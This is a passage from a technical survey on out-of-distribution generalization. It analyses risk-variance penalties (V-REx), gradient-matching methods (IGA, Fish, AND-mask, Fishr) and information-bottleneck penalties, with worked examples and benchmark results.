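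The gradient of V-REx shows what the penalty does during training. As *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) derives, V-REx multiplies each environment's ordinary gradient by

1 + 2λ(R_e − average risk).

If an environment's risk is more than 1/(2λ) below the average, the factor multiplying its gradient is negative, and training pushes the loss there up. The better-performing models tend to be trained with a λ above 100, so a risk just 0.005 below average is enough. Raising the loss is right if the model does well in that environment by using colour, but the penalty also raises it if the model does well because the examples are easy.

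### A gain under covariate shift

A small example from Krueger and colleagues shows how requiring equal risk across environments can address both kinds of shift. The input takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and the label is 0 or 1. A second environment differs from the first only in having more 1s among the labels at input 2, which is concept shift. The two risks are equal only if the model's loss at input 2 is the same for either label, so it has to predict 50% there. A third environment has more inputs of 0 and fewer of 1 than the first, with the same label rule, which is covariate shift. Its risk can match the first environment's only if the average loss at input 0 equals the average loss at input 1. A model of limited capacity then can't have a higher loss at one of these inputs just because that input is rare in training.

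Their other example puts numbers on the gain. A model must say whether each input is COSTLY or CHEAP but has no way to tell them apart, so it can only choose the probability p of answering CHEAP. Mistaking a CHEAP input for a COSTLY one has a loss of 2, and mistaking a COSTLY input for a CHEAP one has a loss of 4. If a fraction q of the inputs is COSTLY, the risk is

R_q(p) = 2(1 − p)(1 − q) + 4pq.

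(*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* describes p as the probability of answering COSTLY, but its formula fits only the reading given here.)

Suppose q is 10% in one training environment and 20% in the other. ERM and group DRO both always answer CHEAP, so their risks are 0.4 and 0.8 in training and 3.6 in a new environment where q is 90%. The two training risks are equal only at p = 1/3, where the risk is 4/3 for every q. No other p has a lower worst-case risk over all values of q. But 4/3 is more than twice ERM's average training risk of 0.6, and ERM is still better in any new environment where q is below a third.

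The gain comes entirely from the model's inability to distinguish the inputs. A model that could distinguish them would have zero risk everywhere, so the penalty would have no variance in risk to reduce. This agrees with Krueger and colleagues' account, in which covariate shift causes trouble when a model has limited capacity or data.

### When equal risks identify the label mechanism

Krueger and colleagues also prove that equal risks can force a model to learn the label mechanism. They assume three things:

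1. The inputs include every direct cause of the label.
2. The environments differ through interventions on the inputs, which leave the label mechanism alone.
3. The irreducible noise is the same at every input.

Their first theorem concerns linear models with squared error. It assumes that, for each input, the environments include three interventions that fix that input at different values. Any linear predictor with the same risk in all the environments must then have the coefficients of the label mechanism.

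The proof supposes that some coefficients are wrong. Among the inputs with wrong coefficients, take one, X_j, that does not influence any of the others, and let d be the error in its coefficient. Fixing X_j at a value x gives the risk

d²x² + 2dx·E[U] + E[U²],

where U is the rest of the prediction error and does not depend on x. This is a quadratic in x, so it can take any one value at most twice. If d = 1 and U has mean 0 and variance 1, for example, the risk is x² + 1, which is the same at x = 2 and x = −2 but at no third point. Three interventions therefore can't all give the same risk unless d is zero. The argument needs only the mean squared errors to match, not their whole distribution as in invariant causal prediction.

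A second theorem drops linearity but requires equal risks under every intervention on the inputs. The third assumption ensures that the label mechanism meets this requirement. Any other predictor has a higher risk in an environment that fixes the inputs at a point where it disagrees with the label mechanism. Because there are infinitely many such environments, Krueger and colleagues offer this theorem only as insight into the principle.

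Equal risks are much weaker evidence of invariance when there are few training environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) analyses a linear case with no more training environments than spurious dimensions. In this case, a predictor that uses spurious features can have the same risk in every training environment, and a lower risk than the best invariant predictor. Its variance penalty is zero, so raising λ does not help. The paper also notes that V-REx assumes more than IRM, because the variance of the label given the right features must be stable across environments as well as its mean.

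### Colored MNIST with unbalanced inputs

To test V-REx where both shifts occur, Krueger and colleagues made three variants of Colored MNIST. In each one, the link between colour and label still differs between the training environments, and a second property differs too:

- **Class imbalance:** the share of digits from 0 to 4, which also changes P(Y).
- **Digit imbalance:** the share of 1, 2, 6 and 7 among the digits that remain after removing 0 and 5.
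- **Colour imbalance:** the share of one shade of red among the reds, and of one shade of green among the greens.

A parameter p sets the imbalance. At p = 0.5 there is none, and at p = 0 the training environments do not overlap. With the original IRM settings, V-REx had clearly higher test accuracy than IRM on all three variants.

Those settings might have suited IRM badly, so Krueger and colleagues also drew 340 random combinations of settings for each value of p and counted how many gave a test accuracy above 50%. Under strong imbalance, no combination passed 50% for IRM. For V-REx, 4.4% did with class imbalance and 23.7% with digit imbalance, both at p = 0.1, and 2.0% did with colour imbalance at p = 0.2. With little imbalance, IRM succeeded more often than V-REx, because V-REx more often learned a degenerate rule such as the opposite of colour. Good settings for V-REx therefore exist,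 but in the class-imbalance case a user would have had to find one of about 15 among the 340 without test data.

The timing of the penalty was also critical. The best results came from raising its weight after about 100 passes through the data, once the network had learned useful features but before it began memorizing the training examples. A network that has memorized them has almost no loss in any environment, so its risks are nearly equal whatever features it uses.

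These results are compatible with Ahuja and colleagues' finding that IRM only matches ERM under covariate shift, because Krueger and colleagues' variants also contain concept shift, which the change in P(X) makes harder for IRM to detect. In *Weighted Risk Invariance*, Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024) suggest that this is because IRMv1 averages a gradient over all the data in an environment, so a violation confined to a small part of the data has little effect on the penalty unless there are many examples.

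All three variants also keep the label noise at 25% for every digit. A model that uses only shape therefore has the same error in each environment, however unbalanced the digits are, so V-REx's third assumption holds. Hofland's (2022) bachelor's thesis, *Understanding Risk Extrapolation (REx) and when it finds Invariant Relationships*, also kept label noise constant in a set of artificial regressions. V-REx did equally well there under covariate, confounded, anticausal and hybrid shifts, given enough data and sufficiently different training environments.

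### Easy and hard inputs

Now suppose easy inputs have 5% label noise and hard inputs have 30%. Easy inputs make up 90% of environment A and 50% of environment B, and P(Y|X) is identical in both. This is pure covariate shift, and no feature is spurious. The best predictor has an error of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5% in A and 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5% in B.

Let x be a model's error on easy inputs and y its error on hard ones. Equal risks require

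0.9x + 0.1y = 0.5x + 0.5y,

which holds only if x = y. No model can get y below 30%, so x has to rise to 30%, and the error is then 30% in both environments. To get there, the model must give the less likely answer for about 28% of the easy inputs. The average error has gone from 12.5% to 30%, and there is no gain in robustness to set against it. Even in an environment with only hard inputs, the original predictor would have had an error of 30%. In every other mix it does better.

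A finite penalty causes part of this damage. If the risk is the error rate, V-REx still selects the best predictor for λ up to 35. At λ = 100, it selects one with error rates of 22% in A and 26% in B.

For MM-REx, the harm starts when the weight on A falls below −1.25. At −1.25, the extrapolated environment is 2.25 times B minus 1.25 times A, so its share of easy inputs is 2.25 × 50% − 1.25 × 90% = 0%. Below that weight, the share is negative and the objective rewards mistakes on easy inputs. The harm therefore comes entirely from guarding against environments that can't exist. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, a weight of −7 still gives a possible environment, the one used for testing. The two training risks alone do not determine which weights give possible environments.

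Wong and colleagues tested this failure on images. They made a version of Colored MNIST in which the rate of label flips depends on the digit, and a second version in which the mix of digits also differs between environments. They chose settings with validation data from the test environment. These are the test accuracies in percent:

| Method | Noise differs by digit | Noise and digit mix both differ |
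|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8 | 51.1 |
| IRM | 67.2 | 61.3 |
| V-REx | 67.4 | 58.2 |
| Weighted risk invariance | 75.1 | 74.7 |

Unequal noise alone does not break V-REx's assumption, since environments with the same mix of digits are still equally difficult. V-REx dropped nine points and IRM six when the shift in digits was added. Wong and colleagues also computed the V-REx penalty directly on a simplified dataset containing only the digit's value and its colour. When all environments had the same digit mix, the penalty was zero for a predictor that used only the digit and 0.0054 for one that used only colour. When the mixes differed, it was 0.0011 for the digit predictor and 0.0004 for the colour predictor, so the penalty favoured the spurious feature.

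### Noise that differs between environments

Difficulty can also vary because, at the same input, the label is noisier in one environment than in another. This occurs in some of the linear regression tasks of Arjovsky and colleagues, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Krueger and colleagues ran V-REx on these tasks and measured the squared error of the estimated coefficients. The table shows the results for the simplest version, which has no hidden confounders. The last column is for a variant of V-REx that subtracts the variance of Y from each risk.

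| What differs between environments | Coefficients on | IRM | V-REx | V-REx minus Var(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in X₂ | X₁ | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.816 |
| Noise in X₂ | X₂ | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.417 |
| Noise in Y | X₁ | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.771 |
| Noise in Y | X₂ | 0.103 | 19.152 | 1.036 |

V-REx works when the noise in X₂ varies and fails badly when the noise in Y does. A short calculation shows why. If both causal effects have size 1, the predictor w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ has the risk

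(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² × Var(X₁) + (1 − w₂)² × (noise in Y) + w₂² × (noise in X₂).

When only the noise in X₂ varies, the risks are equal only if w₂ = 0, and the lowest risk is then at w₁ = 1, which is the label mechanism. When only the noise in Y varies, the risks are equal only if w₂ = 1, and the lowest risk is then at w₁ = 0, so V-REx selects a predictor that uses the effect and ignores the cause.

The regression example that motivated IRM has this problem too. The variance of X₁ and the noise in Y both double from 10 to 20 between the training environments, while the noise in X₂ stays at 1. Exactly equal risks again require w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. If the noise in X₂ rises to 100 in a new environment, this rule has a squared error of 100, compared with 88 for ERM and 10 for the rule based on X₁.

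*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) expands the V-REx penalty for a model that gives a feature a small weight b. Let L_e be the risk in environment e without the feature, and let c_e be the rate at which the risk falls as b grows. The leading term in b is

−2λb × Cov(L_e, c_e),

where the covariance is taken across environments. If the L_e are all equal, this term vanishes, and the penalty mainly resists features whose usefulness varies. If a feature helps most where the risk is highest, the term is negative for positive b, and the penalty encourages the model to adopt that feature even if it is spurious.

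V-REx did better in simulated control tasks, where an agent learns to move a body and to predict its rewards. Krueger and colleagues added noise to the agent's view of its state, then gave it noise-free copies of one or two state variables, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 in the test environment. The copies predict reward better than the noisy originals, but their relation to reward changes with the multiplier. V-REx outperformed IRM and ERM on a walking task and a spinning task, averaged over ten runs, with settings tuned on a third task. Covariate shift and unequal noise both arise naturally in such tasks, and Krueger and colleagues conclude that handling covariate shift helped V-REx more than unequal noise hurt it. They did not vary the two separately, so we can't tell how much unequal noise would outweigh the benefit.

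### Subtracting a baseline or reweighting the inputs

An obvious remedy is to subtract from each risk the part that no model could avoid, then penalize the variance of what remains. Subtracting the variance of Y, an attempt at this, reduced the worst error but ruined performance on the tasks that V-REx had solved (last column of the table).

The regression example suggests why. The variance of Y is 20 in one environment and 40 in the other, and X₁ explains half of it in each. Subtracting this variance from the risk gives the rule based on X₁ scores of −10 and −20, so it fails the equality test. Always predicting zero gets a score of 0 in both environments and passes, and no linear rule that passes has a lower risk. Subtracting the true noise variance instead, 10 and 20, would make the rule based on X₁ the best one that passes. However, finding that variance requires knowing the label mechanism,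 which the method is supposed to discover.

Another baseline is the lowest risk that any model in the chosen class can achieve in that environment. A model's regret is its risk minus this baseline. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) minimizes the largest regret instead of the largest risk. In its example with one noiseless and one noisy distribution, the largest regret is 0.21 when minimizing the largest risk and 0.03 when minimizing the largest regret. It also gives an example in which minimizing the largest risk is arguably the better choice. In practice, the method estimates the baselines by fitting a separate ERM model to each distribution, as *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) describes. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) shows that, in its regression setting, changing an environment's noise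 level does not change the solution that minimizes the largest regret.

The same baseline would fix V-REx in the example with easy and hard inputs. The best predictor has zero regret in both A and B, so a penalty on the variance of regret would be zero for it. With concept shift, however, the best model for a single environment uses spurious features. In the regression example, the best models for the two environments have risks of 0.91 and 0.95, so the rule based on X₁ has regrets of about 9.1 and 19.0, and the penalty would still reject it. Using regret therefore corrects for noise under covariate shift, where ERM with enough data needs no correction, but not in the mixed case for which Krueger and colleagues designed V-REx.

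Wong and colleagues instead change the weights of the examples, so that the penalty compares environments on the same mix of inputs. For a pair of environments, they multiply each loss in one by the probability of its invariant features in the other. In the easy and hard example, the best predictor's weighted risk is

0.9 × 0.5 × 5% + 0.1 × 0.5 × 30% = 3.75%

for A, and the calculation for B gives the same number. They prove that every predictor free of spurious features passes this test. For linear regression with more environments than spurious dimensions, they also prove that only such predictors pass, provided that the reweighted environments are not degenerate. This is the method in the last row of the image results, where it lost only 0.4 points when the digit mix changed.

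The method requires estimates of how common the invariant features are in each environment before those features have been found. Wong and colleagues alternate between estimating these probabilities and training the predictor, but this procedure is not guaranteed to converge. They also assume that the full distribution of the label given the invariant features is stable across environments, so reweighting does not help when the noise at a given input changes between environments.

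Recent work still applies the plain variance penalty to problems described as covariate shift. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, assume that P(Y|X) is the same in training and test data. They use the penalty to train an encoder that guides the creation of synthetic industrial data. One task is to predict the remaining life of simulated jet engines, with environments based on the engines' operating conditions. In single runs, the root-mean-square error was 111.5 without the penalty, 107.6 with a penalty weight of 1 and 108.9 with a weight of 10.

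Cao and colleagues read these results as a U-shaped curve that is best at a weight of 1. But five runs at that weight averaged 108.7 with a standard deviation of about 1, which is no better than the single runs at weights of 0.5 and 10. The penalty probably improved results by two or three percent, but the data do not show which weight is best. The gain is also hard to attribute to invariance, because Cao and colleagues do not report whether remaining life is equally predictable under all operating conditions.

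## Gradient-matching penalties and what equal gradients assume

Two environments can have the same risk at a given setting of a model's parameters even though lowering that risk would take opposite changes in each. Gradient-matching methods therefore compare the slopes of the risks instead of their heights. The gradient of the risk in environment e is

g_e = E_e[∇ℓ(f(X), Y)],

with one component for each parameter. ERM moves the parameters a small step against the average of these gradients, whether or not they agree.

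### Why a shared direction might indicate a shared rule

Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, give the example of two second-hand books of chess puzzles. A previous owner has marked the solutions with red arrows in one book and with handwritten notes in the other. A learner could solve every puzzle by following the arrows and reading the notes, but only learning chess would help with a third book. A learner with only the first book would not have learned to read the notes. Parascandolo and colleagues call such a combination of shortcuts a "patchwork" solution. They expect it to fail in new environments because it emerges only when training pools the old ones.

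In *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021) argue for gradient matching using g₁ and g₂, the gradients of the risk in two environments. A small step of size α against g₁ changes the risk in environment 2 by about −α g₁·g₂. If the inner product g₁·g₂ is positive, the step also lowers the risk in environment 2. If it is negative, the step raises that risk, which suggests that the model is learning something peculiar to environment 1. Gradients also allow a finer comparison than risks, because each environment has only one risk but a gradient component for every parameter.

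Parascandolo and colleagues measure agreement around a trained model by taking all the parameter changes that keep the risk in environment A within ε of its old value and finding the most that the risk in environment B can change. The model's inconsistency is the largest such change over all pairs of environments. It depends on curvature, which is how sharply each risk rises around its minimum. If the curvature in some direction is 0.05 in A and 1 in B, a parameter change in that direction that raises the risk in A by ε raises the risk in B by 20ε.

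### Four ways to compare gradients

Inter-environment gradient alignment (IGA), from Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, penalizes the variance of the gradients across the m training environments:

(1/m) Σ_e ‖g_e − ḡ‖², where ḡ is the average gradient.

Fish, from Shi and colleagues, rewards inner products. Its objective is

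average risk − γ × (average of g_e·g_e′ over pairs of environments).

Directly minimizing a loss that rewards large inner products between the environments' gradients requires second derivatives, so Fish approximates it. It copies the model, trains the copy for one step on each environment in random order, and then moves the original parameters part of the way towards the copy's. Because each step after the first starts where another environment's step ended, the total movement includes a term that increases these inner products.

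The AND-mask of Parascandolo and colleagues changes the update instead of the objective. It updates parameter j with the average gradient only if

|Σ_e sign(g_e,j)| ≥ τm,

and otherwise leaves it alone. At τ = 1 all the signs must agree, and at τ = 0 the method is ordinary gradient descent.

Fishr, from Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, looks at the gradients of single examples. For each parameter it computes their variance within an environment, which gives a vector v_e, and it penalizes

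(1/m) Σ_e ‖v_e − v̄‖², where v̄ is the average of these vectors.

The inner product in Fish grows with the length of the gradients as well as with their alignment. At a solution that is optimal in every training environment, all the gradients are zero, so IGA's penalty and the inner products are zero too. The inner products could be larger elsewhere, so the Fish objective may be lower at a model that is optimal in no training environment. For example, suppose a model has one parameter, and its loss has the same best value of that parameter and a curvature of 1 in two environments. That value minimizes the Fish objective when γ is below ½, but the objective has no minimum when γ is above ½. Shi and colleagues normalized the inner products when they optimized the formula directly, to keep the gradients from exploding.

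### Residuals and features

What these quantities measure is easiest to see in a model's last layer. Suppose the layer is linear and predicts ŷ = w·z from features z = Φ(X), with the loss ½(ŷ − Y)². For the weight on feature z_k, the gradient of one example is

(ŷ − Y) z_k,

the residual times the feature. Ramé and colleagues derive the same product for a binary classifier trained with cross-entropy.

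The mean gradient in environment e is E_e[(ŷ − Y) z_k]. If the mean label given z is the same everywhere and ŷ equals it, the residuals average to zero at every value of z. The mean gradient is then zero in every environment, however the features are distributed and however noisy the labels are. (IRMv1 checks only one combination of these components, the sum weighted by w.)

For the same predictor, the variance of the gradients is

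E_e[Var_e(Y | z) z_k²],

the noise times the squared feature. It changes if the noise changes, if the feature becomes more spread out, or if inputs with noisier labels become more common. The intercept acts as a feature that always equals 1, so its gradient variance is just the mean squared error. Ramé and colleagues conclude that Fishr in the last layer is a version of V-REx that adapts to the features, with squared error in place of cross-entropy.

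The flu clinics show the difference. Let z be 1 for patients who have had contact with a flu case, and apply clinic A's rule at all three clinics. The rule is still correct at B, where contact is more common (80% against 50%), but at C it overstates the risk for patients with contact (40% instead of 20%). (Assume that it is right for C's other patients.)

| Gradient at clinic A's rule | A | B (covariate shift) | C (concept shift) |
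|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, intercept | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Mean, weight on contact | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Variance, intercept | 0.165 | 0.210 | 0.135 |
| Variance, weight on contact | 0.120 | 0.192 | 0.090 |

The mean gradients differ only between clinics with different label rules. The variances differ at all three clinics, and Fishr's penalty is four times as large for A and B, where the rule is correct, as for A and C, where it is not. With binary features, Fishr matches the risk times the frequency of each group of examples that share a feature, because it averages over all the examples. Ramé and colleagues say that it matches the groups' risks. Patients with contact have a squared error of 0.24 at both A and B, and the variances differ (0.120 at A and 0.192 at B) only because such patients are more common at B.

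Unequal noise can also make gradient variances differ between environments that share a label rule. In the regression example that motivated IRM, the predictor based on X₁ has a mean gradient of zero with respect to its weight on X₁ in both environments, but the variance of that gradient is 100 in one and 400 in the other. Matching means therefore mainly tests whether the environments share a label rule, while matching variances also penalizes covariate shift and unequal noise.

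Ramé and colleagues match gradient variances across environments because these variances approximate the curvature of the risk, so matching them might reduce inconsistency. They acknowledge that the approximation is not fully justified in theory, but on Colored MNIST the variances and the curvature had a cosine similarity above 0.99. For a linear layer with squared loss, however, the curvature for the weight on z_k is E_e[z_k²], which does not depend on the label. Equal curvature then requires each feature to have the same mean square in every environment, so covariate shift can make a model inconsistent even if the same parameters are best everywhere.

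Gradient methods are related to older ones that match the features themselves. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that matching second derivatives is similar to CORAL, which matches the covariances of the features. *Moment Alignment* develops this link into a duality between moments of the features and derivatives of the classifier. It also introduces an algorithm that computes the classifier's gradients and second derivatives in closed form and performs about as well as Fishr.

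### Last-layer gradients and gradients over all parameters

The result for mean gradients holds only if the spurious feature has been removed from the layer's inputs. It fails in a linear example from Koyama and Yamaguchi, where the spurious feature X₂ is still an input. X₁ causes Y with a coefficient of 1, and X₂ = eY + noise, where e depends on the environment and every noise term has variance 1. The predictor is θ₁X₁ + θ₂X₂, and the right weights are (1, 0).

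At (1, 0) the gradient for θ₁ is zero, but the gradient for θ₂ is −e, because a little weight on X₂ would lower the risk by an amount that depends on the environment. IGA's penalty is therefore positive at the correct weights. The penalty is zero only at (2, 0), where the gradient is (1, 0) in every environment. These weights ignore X₂ but give a squared error of 2, the same as always predicting zero. Koyama and Yamaguchi solve this by measuring the risk after one further step against the average gradient. With the right step size, that step moves the weights from (2, 0) to (1, 0).

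The extra step does not always help. In the regression example that motivated IRM, the two gradients are equal only at the weights (0, 1), which use the effect X₂ and ignore the cause X₁. The extra step shrinks the weight on X₂ but leaves the weight on X₁ at zero. Koyama and Yamaguchi's theory does not cover this example, because it assumes that the whole distribution of the label given the right features is stable, not just its mean.

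The distortion may not matter much in classification. Kamath and colleagues reduced shape and colour to two bits. In that setup, with the original 25% label noise, equal mean gradients give colour a weight of zero and shape a weight of 2 instead of the correct 0.5. The outputs are four times too large, but the predicted classes are right.

Restricting the penalty to the last layer avoids the problem if the earlier layers have dropped the spurious feature. The last layer then combines only stable features, and its mean gradient is zero at the right rule. A penalty on all the parameters still includes the earlier weights that could reintroduce the spurious feature, and their gradients differ between environments, as the gradient for θ₂ does above.

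Ramé and colleagues tested IGA on OfficeHome, a set of images of everyday objects in four styles. Accuracy was 56.9% when IGA used gradients from the whole network and 67.2% when it used only those from the last layer, compared with 66.4% for ERM. They suggest that early layers need to adapt to each style because the pixels differ so much between styles. For real images, they apply Fishr only in the last layer, partly because the gradients of single examples for a whole network would not fit in memory.

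### Tests in which the label rule changes

Koyama and Yamaguchi mainly assume that the label depends on some features in the same way in every environment. They also require "controllability", which means that every possible environment has a modified version in which the rest of the input adds no information about the label. For a photograph of a dog on grass, the modified version could be a studio picture of the dog in the same wind and light, but in front of a green screen. The condition allows the distribution of the stable features to change.

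The most informative experiment uses an extended version of Colored MNIST to test this. Red and green are still spurious, but each image can also have its blue channel switched on. The label noise is 25% when blue is off and 75% when it is on, so a model has to use both shape and blue. How often blue is on depends on the environment, so a method that required features to have the same distribution everywhere would discard blue. In the worst environment, IGA had an accuracy of 59.4%, IRM 43.0% and ERM 17.6%, and a model using shape alone could reach only 25%. On the original Colored MNIST, IGA scored 62.0%, IRM 59.2% and ERM 17.2%.

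IGA gave these results only when every step used the full training set. With small batches, sampling noise adds to the variance of the gradients, and Koyama and Yamaguchi could not train a good predictor.

Ramé and colleagues describe the shared structure more loosely, as a causal mechanism that stays constant across environments. Their analysis of inconsistency also assumes that training ends at a minimum of the risk in every environment at once, which means that all the mean gradients are already zero. They tested Fishr on Colored MNIST with the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had tuned for IRM. These are the accuracies in percent:

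| Method | Training | Test | Test in greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4 | 14.0 | 71.0 |
| IRM | 71.0 | 65.6 | 66.1 |
| V-REx | 71.7 | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| Fishr, last layer | 71.0 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Fishr, all layers | 69.6 | 71.2 | 70.2 |
| Fishr, all but the last layer | 65.6 | 73.8 | 70.0 |

Similar accuracy across the three columns is a better sign of invariance here than the highest test accuracy. A model that ignored colour would score about the same in all three, as Fishr in the last layer nearly does. The version in the bottom row scores eight points higher in the test environment than in training, so it has probably learned to use colour in reverse, which helps only because the test environment also reverses colour.

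Colored MNIST suits Fishr for the same reason it suits V-REx, since a shape-based predictor has the same gradient variances in every environment. Fishr made the two training risks more equal, as the link between the two methods would suggest. The squared difference between them was 0.01 under ERM and 0.000004 under Fishr.

Ramé and colleagues claim that Fishr is the only method to handle both correlation shift and diversity shift. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines correlation shift as the difference between environments due to shared features whose relation to the label differs, and diversity shift as the difference due to features that only one environment contains. The evidence for the claim comes from DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets with a common tuning procedure. With settings chosen on data from the test environment, Fishr averaged 70.8% and ERM 68.7%.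 About three quarters of this gap comes from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, Fishr averaged 71.1% and ERM 70.5%, so the evidence that Fishr handles diversity shift is a gain of about half a point. With settings chosen on training environments only, the averages over all seven datasets were 67.1% and 66.6%, and both methods failed on Colored MNIST.

Matching means and variances together did better than matching either alone. In the usual test environment of Colored MNIST, accuracy was 50.0% for IGA, 58.9% for Fishr and 66.3% for the combination, again with test data used to choose settings. All three used running averages to reduce sampling noise, and Fishr reached only 34.0% without a running average.

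### Tests in which every environment has its own shortcut

The experiments on Fish and the AND-mask mostly test a different problem, closer to the chess books example. Shi and colleagues built a dataset of squares and ovals in which each training environment has two colours of its own, one for each shape. In the test environment, colour does not predict shape. Fish classified over 90% of the test images correctly with ten training environments, and nearly all of them with 20 or more. ERM's accuracy stayed close to chance with up to 20 environments, and it needed about 40 to reach 95%.

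Each colour indicates the same label in every training environment where it appears. A model that memorizes all the colours is therefore right every time, and its risks and gradients are close to zero in every environment. The IRM, V-REx, IGA and Fishr penalties would also be close to zero for such a model. Shi and colleagues give a linear example in which ERM is optimal in every training environment, and they note that IGA is then identical to ERM. In that example, ERM's accuracy was 97% in training and 57% in the test environment, while Fish's was 93% in both.

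Fish's advantage here comes from the path that training takes. A step that teaches the model one environment's colours does little for the others, while a step that teaches it shape helps in all of them. This advantage requires environment labels. When Shi and colleagues formed the groups at random instead of by environment, test accuracy with ten environments fell from 100% to 50%.

Fish had mixed results on real data. On WILDS, a benchmark of real-world shifts, it raised accuracy for the worst-performing group in a comment-moderation task from 56.0% to 72.8%. But on wildlife photographs from 324 camera locations, its F1 score was 22.0, compared with 31.0 for the benchmark's ERM baseline and 25.1 for Shi and colleagues' own ERM run. They attribute failures like this to the large number of environments. In their DomainBed tests, Fish averaged 67.1% and ERM 67.0%.

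Parascandolo and colleagues assume that one function from inputs to labels holds in every environment, alongside shortcuts that differ between environments. In their main test, the label depends on a pair of interlocking spirals, which are hard to learn, but each environment also has a simple shortcut. A linear classifier on the shortcut features can label the pooled data perfectly. Of the methods tested, including IRM and several standard regularizers, only the AND-mask reached perfect test accuracy.

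Parascandolo and colleagues also treated each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, as its own environment. The AND-mask stopped the network from memorizing random labels, which follow no shared rule, but still let it learn and generalize from the correct labels. In a third test, networks learned to imitate an expert player on 64 levels of a video game, and those trained with the mask had a lower loss on 2,000 test levels. Even so, the researchers do not expect the mask to be practical for all applications.

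The mask is much weaker with few environments. If the signs of a gradient component are random, they all agree in half of the steps with two environments, but in only one step in 512 with ten. A spurious feature can also correlate with the label in the same direction in every training environment. Consider a linear model that uses only colour on Colored MNIST, with colours and labels coded as 1 and −1. The best weight is 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other. Starting from zero, both gradients increase the weight until it reaches 0.6, where the mask stops it. ERM would reach 0.7, so the mask removes little of the model's reliance on colour.

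*SAND-mask* (2021) objects that small, noisy or outlying gradients can easily produce agreement in sign, so it also requires similar magnitudes. Sign agreement also depends on how the inputs are represented. Koyama and Yamaguchi ran the AND-mask on two linear problems with five training environments, and its test error was at most 0.01. After they mixed the inputs with a matrix, which preserves their information, the error was 0.46 on one problem and 0.50 on the other. Mixing made almost no difference to IGA, but its error was within 0.03 of ERM's in every case.

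### Gradient agreement as evidence of invariance

Later work has mostly kept the idea that agreement between gradients indicates invariance. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) proves, for one family of causal models, that a predictor satisfying a strong form of causal invariance has equal gradients in all environments. The practical methods rely on the converse, that equal gradients lead to an invariant predictor, but the paper says only that matching gradients would encourage this. The model that memorizes colours is a counterexample to the converse, since its gradients are all close to zero and therefore agree.

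*How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) makes a more limited claim about gradient alignment. Its analysis connects aligned gradients to generalization in the training environments, and aligned features to generalization in the test environment.

There is less evidence from regression. Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022), in *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, tested IGA, IRM and V-REx on predicting the energy stored in a stretched block from a map of its stiffness. In their covariate-shift task, the stiff part of the block is 100 or 90 times as stiff as the rest in training and 75 or 50 times as stiff in the tests, while the physics stays the same. The penalties beat ordinary training in most cases across this task and others with a changed mechanism or biased sampling, but Yuan and colleagues conclude that methods need to become more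 robust across different kinds of shift.

*Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) replaces the penalty with a direct search for parameters where gradients from different environments agree. After a short period of ordinary training, the method adds random noise to the parameters and looks for nearby points where the loss is lower and the least similar pair of gradients is more similar. It measures similarity by the angle between gradients, ignoring their length. Starting this search early probably matters, because near a solution that fits every environment, the gradients are almost zero and their angles mostly reflect sampling noise.

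## Bottleneck penalties and the assumption that spurious features are surplus

The penalties of IRM, V-REx and gradient matching respond to conflict between environments, so they have little effect on a model that already fits every training environment perfectly. Bottleneck methods instead penalize the amount of information in the features, even when there is no such conflict. They follow the information bottleneck principle that a representation should compress the input as far as possible while keeping the information relevant to the label. For a deterministic representation Φ, the information kept is the entropy H(Φ(X)), which measures in bits how unpredictable the features are. The approach assumes that spurious features are surplus, meaning that a model can drop them and still predict the training labels equally well.

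### Fully and partially informative features

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, make this assumption precise. Invariant features Φ*(X) are fully informative if, in every environment,

Y is independent of X given Φ*(X),

so that the rest of the input adds nothing once Φ*(X) is known. They are partially informative if the rest of the input adds something in at least one environment. In the original Colored MNIST, shape is only partially informative, because colour helps to predict which labels were flipped. In the version with noiseless labels and selected images, shape is fully informative. Ahuja and colleagues argue that most datasets labelled by people are of the second kind, since an annotator who can see the cow does not need the pasture. A blurred photograph might be an exception.

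Fully informative features with a stable label rule imply covariate shift, which ERM can handle given enough data on every kind of input. The difficulty is that a new environment may contain inputs that no training environment contained. Suppose that shape x₁ is 0 or 1 and equals the label, and that colour x₂ matches it 90% of the time in training. A linear classifier predicts 1 when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ (w₁ + w₂)/2.

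Every such classifier with w₁ larger than the absolute value of w₂ makes no training errors. If the risk is the error rate, each one has zero risk in every training environment, so all of them satisfy IRM's constraint and V-REx cannot distinguish between them. More training environments of the same kind would not help. If colour takes the value −1 in a new environment, the classifier with weights of 1 and 0.9 gives an image of shape 1 a score of 0.1, below its threshold of 0.95, and misclassifies it. The classifier with weights of 1 and 0 classifies it correctly.

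These two classifiers differ in entropy, which can be computed from the training data alone. The first classifier's score takes four values and has an entropy of 1.47 bits, while the second's takes two values and has an entropy of 1 bit. The score of a classifier that uses only colour also has an entropy of 1 bit, but that classifier is wrong 10% of the time. Therefore, among the classifiers that make no errors, the one with the lowest entropy uses only shape.

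### Guarantees and overlapping support

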